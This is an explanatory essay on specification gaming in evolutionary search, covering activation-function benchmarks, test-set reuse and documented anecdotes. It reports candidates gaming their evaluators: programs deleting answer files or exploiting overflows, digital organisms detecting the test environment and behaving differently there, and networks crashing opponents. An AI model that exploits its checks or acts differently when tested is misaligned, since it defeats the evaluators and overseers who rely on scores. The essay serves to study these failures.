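# Specification gaming in evolutionary search: do evolved components overfit the benchmark that selects them?

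## How does an evolutionary search use a score, and how can the score mislead it?

An evolutionary search automates design through repeated trial and selection. A program generates a set of candidates, which may be robot controllers, pieces of code or parts of a neural network. It scores each candidate, discards the low scorers and makes altered copies of the others. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score. The evaluator is everything that produces that score in practice: the simulator, the test data, the scoring code and the hardware.

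Evolutionary search is inspired by biology but requires very little of it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. A program meets them by copying a data structure in memory, changing parts of the copy at random and using the score to choose which copies survive.

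The designer chooses the fitness function, usually as a stand-in for a quality that is harder to write down. For example, someone who wants a robot with a stable gait might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. The search has access only to that distance. Robots that walk farther have stable gaits often enough for the method to be useful, but the score misleads the search when a controller covers the distance without a stable gait.

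### One turn of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is a classic form of evolutionary search. *The Quest for the Golden Activation Function* (Basirat and Roth, 2018) used one to look for new formulas inside image-recognition networks. A small version of that procedure, with real formulas and invented scores, shows each step. Each candidate is a formula that turns one number x into another, with separate halves for negative and positive x. Its score is the percentage of photographs that a network labels correctly when it uses the formula.

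| Candidate | Output when x < 0 | Output when x ≥ 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | x/(1 + e^−x) | x/(1 + e^−x) | 92.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | x | 91.8% |
| ELU | e^x − 1 | x | 91.2% |
| Sine | sin x | sin x | 74.0% |

These four formulas are the population. To score them, the program trains one network with each formula. Selection keeps the best two, Swish and ReLU, as parents. Crossover combines them into two children, one with the negative half of Swish and the positive half of ReLU, and the other with the reverse. Mutation changes a half at random, so the second child's negative half might change from 0 to sin x. The program then trains a network with each child and obtains, say, 92.3% and 91.5%. The parents and children form the next generation, whose average score is 91.9%, up from 87.3%, and the loop starts again.

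Basirat and Roth ran the loop with 40 candidates for eight generations. They took the top 15% as parents and added mutated copies of roughly half the rest, which keeps some variety in the population. They also allowed another kind of crossover, which combines the parents' halves with an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, so formulas can grow longer over generations. In their pseudocode, the program scores only the new offspring, so a parent keeps competing on the score from its one training run, even if that run was lucky.

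### What an activation function does

Formulas like those in the table are activation functions. A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds constants and passes the results through the activation function. Without that last step, extra layers would add nothing. A layer that computes 3x + 1, followed by one that computes 2y + 4, amounts to a single layer that computes 6x + 6. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the general form:

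w₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (w₂W₁)x + (w₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is again one linear layer. Putting ReLU, which is max(0, x), between the two layers of the small example gives 2·max(0, 3x + 1) + 4. This stays at 4 until x reaches −1/3 and then rises. A single linear layer can't produce that bend, and many such bends together let a network draw complicated boundaries between classes. ReLU is also a pointwise function, which means it maps each number separately, without using the other images in the same batch.

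Many non-linear functions would prevent the collapse. The choice among them matters mostly because of training, which adjusts each weight according to a gradient, a measure of how the error would change if that weight changed. The program computes gradients backwards through the network, multiplying them at each layer by the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid, an older S-shaped function, has a slope of at most 1/4, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink a gradient by a factor of a million, ignoring the effect of the weights. The early layers then barely learn. ReLU avoids this for positive inputs, where its slope is exactly 1, but its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so no information flows there. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gains from better activation functions to well-behaved gradients and signals rather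 than to any increase in what the network can represent.

*Activation Functions in Deep Learning* (2021) compared 18 activation functions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with five training runs for each function. In a network called ResNet50, the sigmoid reached 80.13% accuracy, ReLU 93.74%, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, 93.81%. The sigmoid was more than 13 points below the other two, which differed by only 0.07 points. That difference is much smaller than the spread across runs, which was 0.34 points for ReLU and 0.46 for GELU. A search by accuracy will therefore eliminate the sigmoid very quickly but have a much harder time ranking the good functions. There are also many candidates to rank. In *Three Decades of Activations*, Kunc and Kléma (2024) catalogued 400 published activation functions and noted that researchers keep reinventing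 existing ones by accident.

### When a test set stops being one

Accuracy used as a fitness score has to be measured on some set of images, and machine learning researchers divide their data by purpose. They use training data to set a network's weights, and a selection set, usually called validation or development data, to compare trained networks and pick one. They keep a test set out of both steps and use it once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen network will do on new images.

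*Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge handout for students, uses a story to explain why the last set is needed. A developer's method scores 64% on 100 test items, against a rival's 68%. The developer changes a setting and tries again, and after eight experiments gets 77%. Yet both methods may have a true accuracy of 70%, if each is reliable on 40% of items and no better than a coin flip on the other 60%. In that case, changing the settings only changes which of the 60 uncertain items the method happens to get right. A single try would score 77% or more about one time in twenty, and at least one of eight independent tries would do so about three times in ten.

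Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, points out that a held-out score is accurate only when the model is independent of the held-out data. Once somebody modifies a model in response to the score, that independence is lost, and the score can keep rising while true performance doesn't improve. A genetic algorithm breaks the independence by design, even if no person looks at the data, because every new generation descends from formulas that did well on those particular images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way around this problem and says that the only safe approach known before was to use a fresh holdout set for each dependent step.

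A dataset's name is therefore a poor guide to its role. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists widely used programs that tune on the same labelled data they use for their reported scores. The code for three image-recognition systems, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, prints the word "test" next to scores from ImageNet's validation images. The paper's own experiments did find inflated scores, but the inflation was usually smaller than the variation between runs. Basirat and Roth's search computes fitness from each network's "train and test performance", so the test images are used for selection from the first generation on.

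### Loopholes without intent

A score can mislead in worse ways than inflating accuracy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

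Krakovna and her co-authors count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort the cases in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, by which of the two is at fault. In some cases, the score is flawed, and the fix is to reward something else. In others, the score is reasonable but the environment contains a glitch or an omission, and the fix is to repair the environment. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment jointly define the task. Gaming through a flaw or leak in the scoring machinery can be called an evaluator exploit.

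An evolutionary search has no plan, although words like "gaming" and "cheating" suggest one. Mutation produces variants regardless of their merit. A variant that scores higher for any reason leaves more copies, and the next mutations start from those copies. The procedure does not distinguish points earned by solving the task from points earned through a loophole. According to Lehman and colleagues, loopholes turn up so often because exploiting one is frequently simpler than doing the task, so random variation is likely to find it sooner. For example, Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994, bred for speed over the ground, at first grew tall and fell over.

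Selection can only favour loopholes that variation can produce. A pointwise formula takes one number and returns another, so it cannot open the file of correct answers or alter the scoring code. A search restricted to such formulas can therefore find few exploits, though it can still go wrong in other ways.

### Exploits, luck and specialisation

A winner's score can exceed its true quality for three reasons. To tell them apart, researchers can retrain the winner with a new random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance elements of training), test it on new data of the same kind, or test it in a new setting, such as another network or dataset.

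| Reason for the high score | New random seed | Fresh data of the same kind | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of the formula or evaluator | Stays high | Stays high, unless the flaw was in the old data | Stays high wherever the flaw persists; collapses under a corrected evaluator |
| Luck | Falls on average, if the luck was in the training run | Falls on average, if the luck was in the test items | The lucky part of the lead is gone |
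| Specialisation | Stays high | Stays high | Lead shrinks, vanishes or reverses |

An exploit is the most repeatable of these. Even with new weights and a new block, the Lego arm would flip the block again and collect the same reward. Repeating the test under the same rules therefore doesn't protect against exploits, and somebody has to look at what the candidate does or measure the intended quality separately.

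Because of luck, the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate its candidate's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the toy example, the child with 92.3% may be no better than its parents, and a second training run might well give 91.9%. *train test split* (2025), a blog post, simulates the effect by choosing the best of 24 configurations of a simple model on 100 test points, then checking the winner on 10,000 new points. Over 600 repetitions, the winning score was too high by 1.5 percentage points on average.

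An activation function can score well by luck because of either the random seed or the images used for selection. A lucky seed can produce a network that really is better and still does well on fresh images, even though its activation function may be no better than the alternatives. An activation function that happens to suit the selection images will keep part of that advantage however many new seeds are tried. Testing whether the function itself is good therefore requires changing both the seed and the data.

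Specialisation gives a component a real advantage, but only in a narrow range of settings. In the 2021 benchmark, CELU, a smooth function related to ELU, came first of the 18 functions on ResNet50 with 94.09%. On VGG16, an older design without ResNet50's shortcut connections between layers, it came third from last with 88.11%, against 92.84% for ReLU. CELU's lead on ResNet50 is small enough to be partly luck, but its deficit of almost five points on VGG16 is too large for that, since its five runs there had a spread of 0.14. Vitvitskyi and colleagues found a more extreme case in their own search, where functions that used statistics of the whole batch overfitted the small synthetic datasets used to select them.

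Whether specialisation counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. A function that works well only on one network and one dataset is a success if the designer needed it only there, but not if the designer wanted a generally better activation function and used that benchmark as a stand-in. The term fits lucky candidates less well, because their high scores come from chance rather than from anything they do.

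The blog post reports that the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht divides overfitting into statistical (a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate), adaptive (people consult the test set too often) and contextual (the new data differ from the old). The first two both count as luck here, and the third is close to specialisation. His scheme does not include exploits, but the literature on Goodhart's law does. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adopts four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. One is "regressional" Goodhart, an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, which includes the winner's curse. In another, "extremal" Goodhart, optimisation pushes candidates out of the range where the correlation held, as with a body so tall that falling counts as speed.

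A winner's score can have several of these causes at once, so the order of the re-tests matters. A function that loses its lead on a new network may have been specialised to the old one, or it may never have had a real lead. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a retrained network and fresh data in the original setting.

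## How have simulated creatures and robots scored well without doing the task?

Exploits are easiest to recognise in candidates with bodies, because anyone who watches a replay can see whether a creature is walking. Lehman and colleagues report many such cases. In some, the fitness function rewarded the wrong thing, and in others a fault in the simulator let bodies move in ways no real body could.

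### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of rigid blocks with movable joints, each controlled by a small neural network that applied forces at the joints. A genetic algorithm varied the bodies and networks together, usually keeping the best fifth of 300 creatures each generation. To evolve movement on land, Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike motions that would push a creature along, but the early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

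Taller towers scored higher because they moved farther when they fell. A tower of height h that topples without sliding moves its centre sideways by about h/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20, so a 4-metre tower scores 0.2 metres per second and an 8-metre tower scores 0.4. A mutation that lengthens a block raises this score immediately. Walking requires several joints to push in the right order, and a half-formed gait may score nothing.

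Sims kept speed as the measure but changed the start of the trial. The simulator first ran without friction or joint forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable minimum height, then began measuring speed. A creature that could not stand unaided therefore lost its stored energy before it could use that energy to raise its score. In principle, a body that stood firmly on a broad base and later tipped itself over could still have raised its score by falling.

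His swimming measure had similar protections. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles scored poorly. It also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so a single push at the start was not enough to score well.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the beginning, so a tower that stayed still would score nothing.

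Some of the creatures in the next experiments were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, but they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. The formula still tracked that foot, so the score again grew with the length of the body.

Sims had scored jumping by a similar-sounding measure, the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, an upside-down pole gains little, because its head is then near the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Krcah closed the second loophole.

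### Simulators that broke their own physics

A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps. For his swimming creatures, Sims at first used the simplest procedure, Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. The error this causes is easy to calculate for a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring:

new position = x + v·Δt

new velocity = v − ω²x·Δt

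Here x is the part's distance from its resting position, v is its velocity, Δt is the length of the time step and ω measures how rapidly the part swings. The energy of the motion is proportional to v² + ω²x², and without friction it should stay constant. Substituting the new position and velocity gives a different result:

new energy = (1 + ω²Δt²) × old energy

If ωΔt is 0.01, each step adds only 0.01% to the energy. If the part swings fifty times faster, each step adds 25%. Sims's swimmers were more complicated than a spring, but Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern. Euler's method worked well for typical motion, but creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from its errors and swam at unrealistic speeds. The simulator that Sims published used a more accurate method, which adjusts the time step based on an estimate of the error.

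Other faults in Sims's simulator raised creatures' scores too. When a jumping creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. In other runs, creatures could move by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. After Sims fixed such errors, the search produced many forms of movement that obeyed the laws of physics.

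Nick Cheney and his colleagues met a related problem when they evolved soft robots, built from small cells of muscle-like and supporting material, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb that treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The search produced bodies of only a few cells, which were simulated in steps so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upward to correct the overlap, and repeated corrections made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

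The video game NERO, released in 2005, let players train robot soldiers by evolution while the game was running. Players could place walls around the robots to teach them to steer around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The wiggle worked because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO ran on. Lehman and colleagues don't give the exact fitness measure, but any measure that rewarded reaching the other side would have favoured the shorter route over the wall. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

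Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes are the best documented of these cases. Feldt was evolving programs to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and after every 10 metres of cable the program decides how hard to brake. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes a fitness function that adds up penalties over 25 simulated landings, so a perfect program scores zero. The penalties cover four failures:

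- stopping the plane beyond the system's critical length of 335 metres;
- putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable;
- slowing the pilot by more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity;
- pulling on the plane's hook harder than its structure allows.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. Lehman and colleagues explain that the programs applied a braking force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero. The programs then received no penalty for straining the plane or pilot.

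In an earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), Feldt wrote instead that the programs returned "not-a-number", a value that computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. In a particular state of the simulation, this value made the plane appear to stop without any energy being spent. The two versions may describe parts of the same event, because a number that overflows can lead to an undefined result a few operations later. An undefined value could also pass a safety check such as "is this force greater than 360?", because standard computer arithmetic treats that comparison as false.

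Feldt fixed the fault, reviewed the simulator for similar ones and restarted the experiment. The real task was hard. In the published results, which cover 80 evolved programs tested on 10,000 landings each, the best program failed on 3.9% of landings and the average program on 13%.

### Why the two faults need different repairs

Some of these exploits depended on how the creatures were scored, and others on errors in the simulated physics. If built in the real world, Sims's towers would still fall over, and Krcah's pole would still land on its head with its foot in the air. A better simulator would have reproduced both exploits, so the experimenters had to change what they measured or when they measured it. The twitching swimmer and the wall-climbing robot would fail in reality, so the experimenters had to correct the physics. Changing the swimmer's score from average speed to distance, for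 example, would not have stopped the exploit, because free energy helps with almost any measure of movement.

Designers can also look for faults in simulated physics more easily in advance than faults in a fitness function, because the laws of physics provide a standard that doesn't depend on the task. A programmer can check that a simulated body never gains more energy than its muscles supply, and the same test works for swimming, jumping and walking. There is no comparable test for a fitness function, because the only standard is the designer's intention. Krcah's second formula was a sensible response to the first exploit, but it allowed another.

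Adding random noise to the simulator would probably divide the cases the same way. It might stop a trick from working if the trick depends on two corners meeting at an exact angle, but it wouldn't stop a tall tower from falling over.

Repairs can mix the two approaches. Cheney's team corrected the physics, but they also raised the minimum body size, which removed the offending candidates from the search. Sims's settling period changed only the starting conditions, not the speed formula or the law of gravity. These cases support Dharna and colleagues' description of the boundary between score and environment as fuzzy. The choice of repair still matters, because a ban on very small bodies alone would protect Cheney's experiment from one exploit but leave the underlying collision error for any other body that triggered it.

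A person usually had to find the fault, as in Feldt's case. Feldt reports that the exploit soon spread through the whole population, which made it obvious that something was wrong, and that tracing a single simulated landing was enough to find the error. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch their evolved solutions regularly and to look for ways a candidate could exploit seemingly harmless design decisions.

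### Strange solutions that did the task

A bizarre method can still accomplish the intended task. In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. The search program, MAP-Elites, keeps a varied collection of good solutions instead of only the single best one. With a working gripper, it found ways to grasp the box and even to launch it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found ways to hit the box with the gripper that forced the fingers apart. The fingers then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it to many positions.

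The score was accurate in this case, since the box really did reach those places. The researchers had wrongly assumed that disabling the gripper's own movement would prevent grasping. If they had wanted to learn what an arm can do without grasping, they could not have used this result and would have had to hold the fingers shut. The solution did work as a way of moving boxes. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix.

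In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6 to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, the search took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and found that a bug had completely disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, the arm slowly moved its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, using the inertia to turn the whole robot, and repeated this until it reached the target. The bug made the task harder, but the arm still did the intended task. Slow progress had alerted them to the problem, whereas Feldt had become suspicious because progress was too fast.

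A six-legged robot is perhaps the clearest example of a surprising but legitimate solution. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a large library of walking styles, so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly find one that still worked. They classified each style by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and used the MAP-Elites algorithm to find the fastest style for every combination. One combination required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time, which the team thought impossible. For that combination, the search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not count against the robot. The solution met the literal request and also served its purpose, because a robot with damaged feet might need to move that way.

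Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used physical robots, so a faulty simulator can't explain their results. They evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels to make the robots drive towards a lamp. In the textbook design, each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers gently towards the light. Many of the evolved robots spun in eccentric loops instead, and some reversed into the light while facing the dark. Spinning was the better design, although it looked wasteful. It still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design couldn't correct its course quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to get them stuck in corners.

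### What the anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories and received 90 submissions. They chose a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a selected submission became a co-author of the article, so people who had been present vouched for each account. This gives the stories more authority than the laboratory gossip in which many had previously circulated, but it also means that the witnesses are largely the article's own authors.

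The collection cannot show how often evolutionary searches go wrong, because nobody counted the searches that produced no surprise. The ratio of 32 published anecdotes to 90 submissions reflects only the editors' choice. Two of the article's four categories cover solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resembled biology, so not all 32 anecdotes concern gaming. Based on their experience rather than a measurement, Lehman and colleagues write that the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select.

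There is better evidence that these exploits recur. Sims and Krcah used different simulators and measured different skills, yet both searches produced creatures that used height to score well. Sims's creatures gained free energy from badly simulated motion or contact, and so did Cheney's soft robots almost twenty years later. Some of the evidence also predates the collection. Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also points to a video that includes "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a reel of outtakes showing unexpected methods of cheating. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which re-implements Sims's work on ordinary computers, highlights deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines and pitfalls in using them for such experiments.

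Lehman and colleagues anticipate the objection that the failures were obvious mistakes, since anyone could have predicted that a tall tower would fall. They attribute much of the objection's force to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. They ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway and argue that researchers are well placed to report their own surprise. But memory can also exaggerate surprise, and the two explanations of Feldt's bug show that technical details can change between tellings.

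Krcah's experience answers the sceptic better than an appeal to psychology does. He had already seen creatures score by being tall and designed a new formula to prevent it, but in the next search creatures used their height to score in another way. In any case, surprise matters less than the mismatch between the score and the designer's intention.

The editors preferred striking stories, so the collection makes exploits look more dramatic than they usually are. Exploits are also more common than the ordinary research literature suggests, because such surprises usually go unpublished. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons: many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report, the incidents often have little to do with the research question, and articles conventionally present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one.

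Feldt's own publications fit this explanation. In his 1998 article, he insists that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because it is a single point of failure for every program it scores, but his account of the method and results omits the error that the search had exposed. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) extends the experiment to 400 programs and examines what developers can learn about a problem from evolved programs. The error would have suited that subject, but the experiment, results and discussion omit it too. Feldt does describe it in his 2002 report on using evolution to test software, where he quotes the researcher Peter Bentley as saying of such loopholes that "the bugs are never reported in any publication".

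Bentley and Feldt later contributed to the 2020 collection, so they do not independently corroborate it. But they made the same complaint 18 years earlier, before anyone had asked them for anecdotes. It is therefore reasonable to believe that published articles understate the number of exploits, though nobody knows by how much. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, but recognise that a survey would also depend on self-reports. To get a firmer estimate, researchers would need to record every search in advance and inspect every winner, including those with unremarkable scores.

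The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers a wider range of methods. Its 26 anecdotes come from more than 100 researchers across machine learning, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Scientists recounted 16 of these first-hand for the article. The other ten come from interviews, publications and other public accounts, and the editors sometimes contacted the people involved for details. The editors mostly left out tests staged to see whether an AI system would deceive or threaten someone. They concentrated on behaviour that emerged while researchers were pursuing something else, which makes the examples more relevant to everyday research.

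Like the first collection, the sequel doesn't give the total number of experiments from which its anecdotes were drawn. It also includes successes, such as AlphaGo's famous move that surprised Go experts in 2016, so not all of its 26 anecdotes are cases of gaming. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both collections, which makes the second more an extension of the first than an independent check on it. It does show that exploits are not limited to evolution. Dharna and colleagues go further and call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI, but a curated set of stories can't show how often it occurs.

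Both collections are also limited to exploits that somebody noticed, and more submissions would not change that. Krcah's scores rose almost tenfold, Feldt's programs were nearly perfect within a few generations, and the NERO robots visibly walked up walls. Nobody would have had a reason to investigate an exploit that improved a score by 1% and looked normal on video.

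## How have evolved programs and circuits exploited their tests?

A faulty program is harder to spot than a tower that falls over. The search usually scores programs and circuits on a fixed set of tests and uses only the total. A genetic algorithm that selects activation functions by test accuracy works the same way, with labelled images as the tests. In most of the cases below, a candidate gained points or information in a way the designers had overlooked.

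### Tests that a broken program could pass

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg then deletes pieces of the code or copies them elsewhere in the program, and favours the variants that pass more tests. It stops when a variant passes them all.

Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but did not check that they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

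Comparing each output with a stored correct answer would close that gap, but programs may be able to alter the stored answers. In a different experiment, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to a target kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test code assigned a perfect score when the files were missing. The deletion gave other candidates perfect scores too, so a single random variant ruined the measurement without gaining any advantage over them.

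In a third project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent endless computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit, which did not count elapsed time.

### Patterns in the trial

The way a test presents its questions can also reveal the answers. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied why neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. They evolved networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Each network encountered the objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them. The researchers changed, each generation, which objects were edible, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

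Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its most recent reward signal. A longer test with new objects would not have exposed this if food and poison still alternated. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves more often. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with high mutation rates, without the complication of organisms becoming faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system removed it.

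Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, which made the test recognizable. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to recognize the test. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It faced the test only once per mutation but could benefit from the task for the rest of its life. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would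 have outpaced its ancestors.

### Opponents and games that malfunctioned

When candidates compete against other programs, those programs are part of the evaluator. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential activation function, which let it choose squares over an enormous range. Such a unit turns an input of 20 into about 485 million.

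The search found that opening with a move extremely far away won many games, because the opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The activation function contributed to this exploit because its output went to programs that accepted any coordinate. A large output has no comparable effect in an image-recognition test, where the network's outputs only determine which label it picks.

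A team at the University of Freiburg evolved networks to score points in the Atari game Q*bert, and the networks found two bugs in the game's code. In the first, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected points for the kill. The game did not deduct a life, so the player could repeat this until the trial ended. In the second, a particular sequence of moves completed the first level but did not start the next. The platforms blinked while the score kept rising, and the record for the game went from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the second bug.

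### A suspicious program that was correct

Some results that look too good to be true are valid solutions. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which some input bits form an address and the program must return the data bit at that address. The system evolved solutions with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. Hodjat's team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested the tiny solution on every possible input and found that it was always correct.

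The solution was small because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. For example, if an earlier rule has handled every case in which a certain bit is 1, a later rule can assume that the bit is 0 without checking. The rules might fail in a system that evaluated them in another order, but they did the whole task in the system they evolved for.

Hodjat could settle the question by testing every input, because a multiplexer with two address bits and four data bits has only 64. Nobody can test an image classifier on every possible photograph, so checking a suspiciously good one requires other evidence, such as its performance on new images.

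Another of Lehman and colleagues' examples is harder to classify. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. One organism achieved a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. The solution works on that trail but is also specialised to it, because a fixed count would fail on a longer or shorter one.

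### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

Electronic circuits can exploit regularities that no programmer would think to include in a simulation. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved circuits on a real chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. The search used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a different steady voltage for each. It had no clock or external timing components, and its cells reacted in nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones' cycles.

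Each generation contained 50 circuits. To score one, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the total output voltage during each burst:

fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (sum of 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of 10 kHz readings)|

A circuit therefore scored well if its average voltage differed between the tones. Thompson had closed two loopholes in advance. He randomized the order of the bursts each time, so a circuit could not score by alternating its output. He also made the constants k₁ and k₂ differ by about 0.7%, because the measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit just passed its input through to its output. Without this correction, the search became stuck on these useless circuits.

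The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output appeared perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then froze as many cells as possible at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 working cells. Some of these had no path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

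The circuit did the task, even for tones that had played no part in selection. Its output was steady at one voltage for frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and at the other for those below about 1.6 kHz. Thompson had wanted evolution to use the chip's physical properties freely, so the unconnected cells did not violate the design. The circuit's weakness was that it had specialised to the physical properties of one small piece of silicon.

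To measure this dependence, Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip. The original best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original best circuit also performed worse in later tests on a different chip of the same type. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that occurred during evolution and made errors outside that range, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. Temperature therefore mattered less than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

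Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe circuits that scored well without doing the task. The goal was to build an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Its target frequency was 25 kHz. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, and early attempts that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Layzell therefore gave partial credit for a strong output, even if it was just noise:

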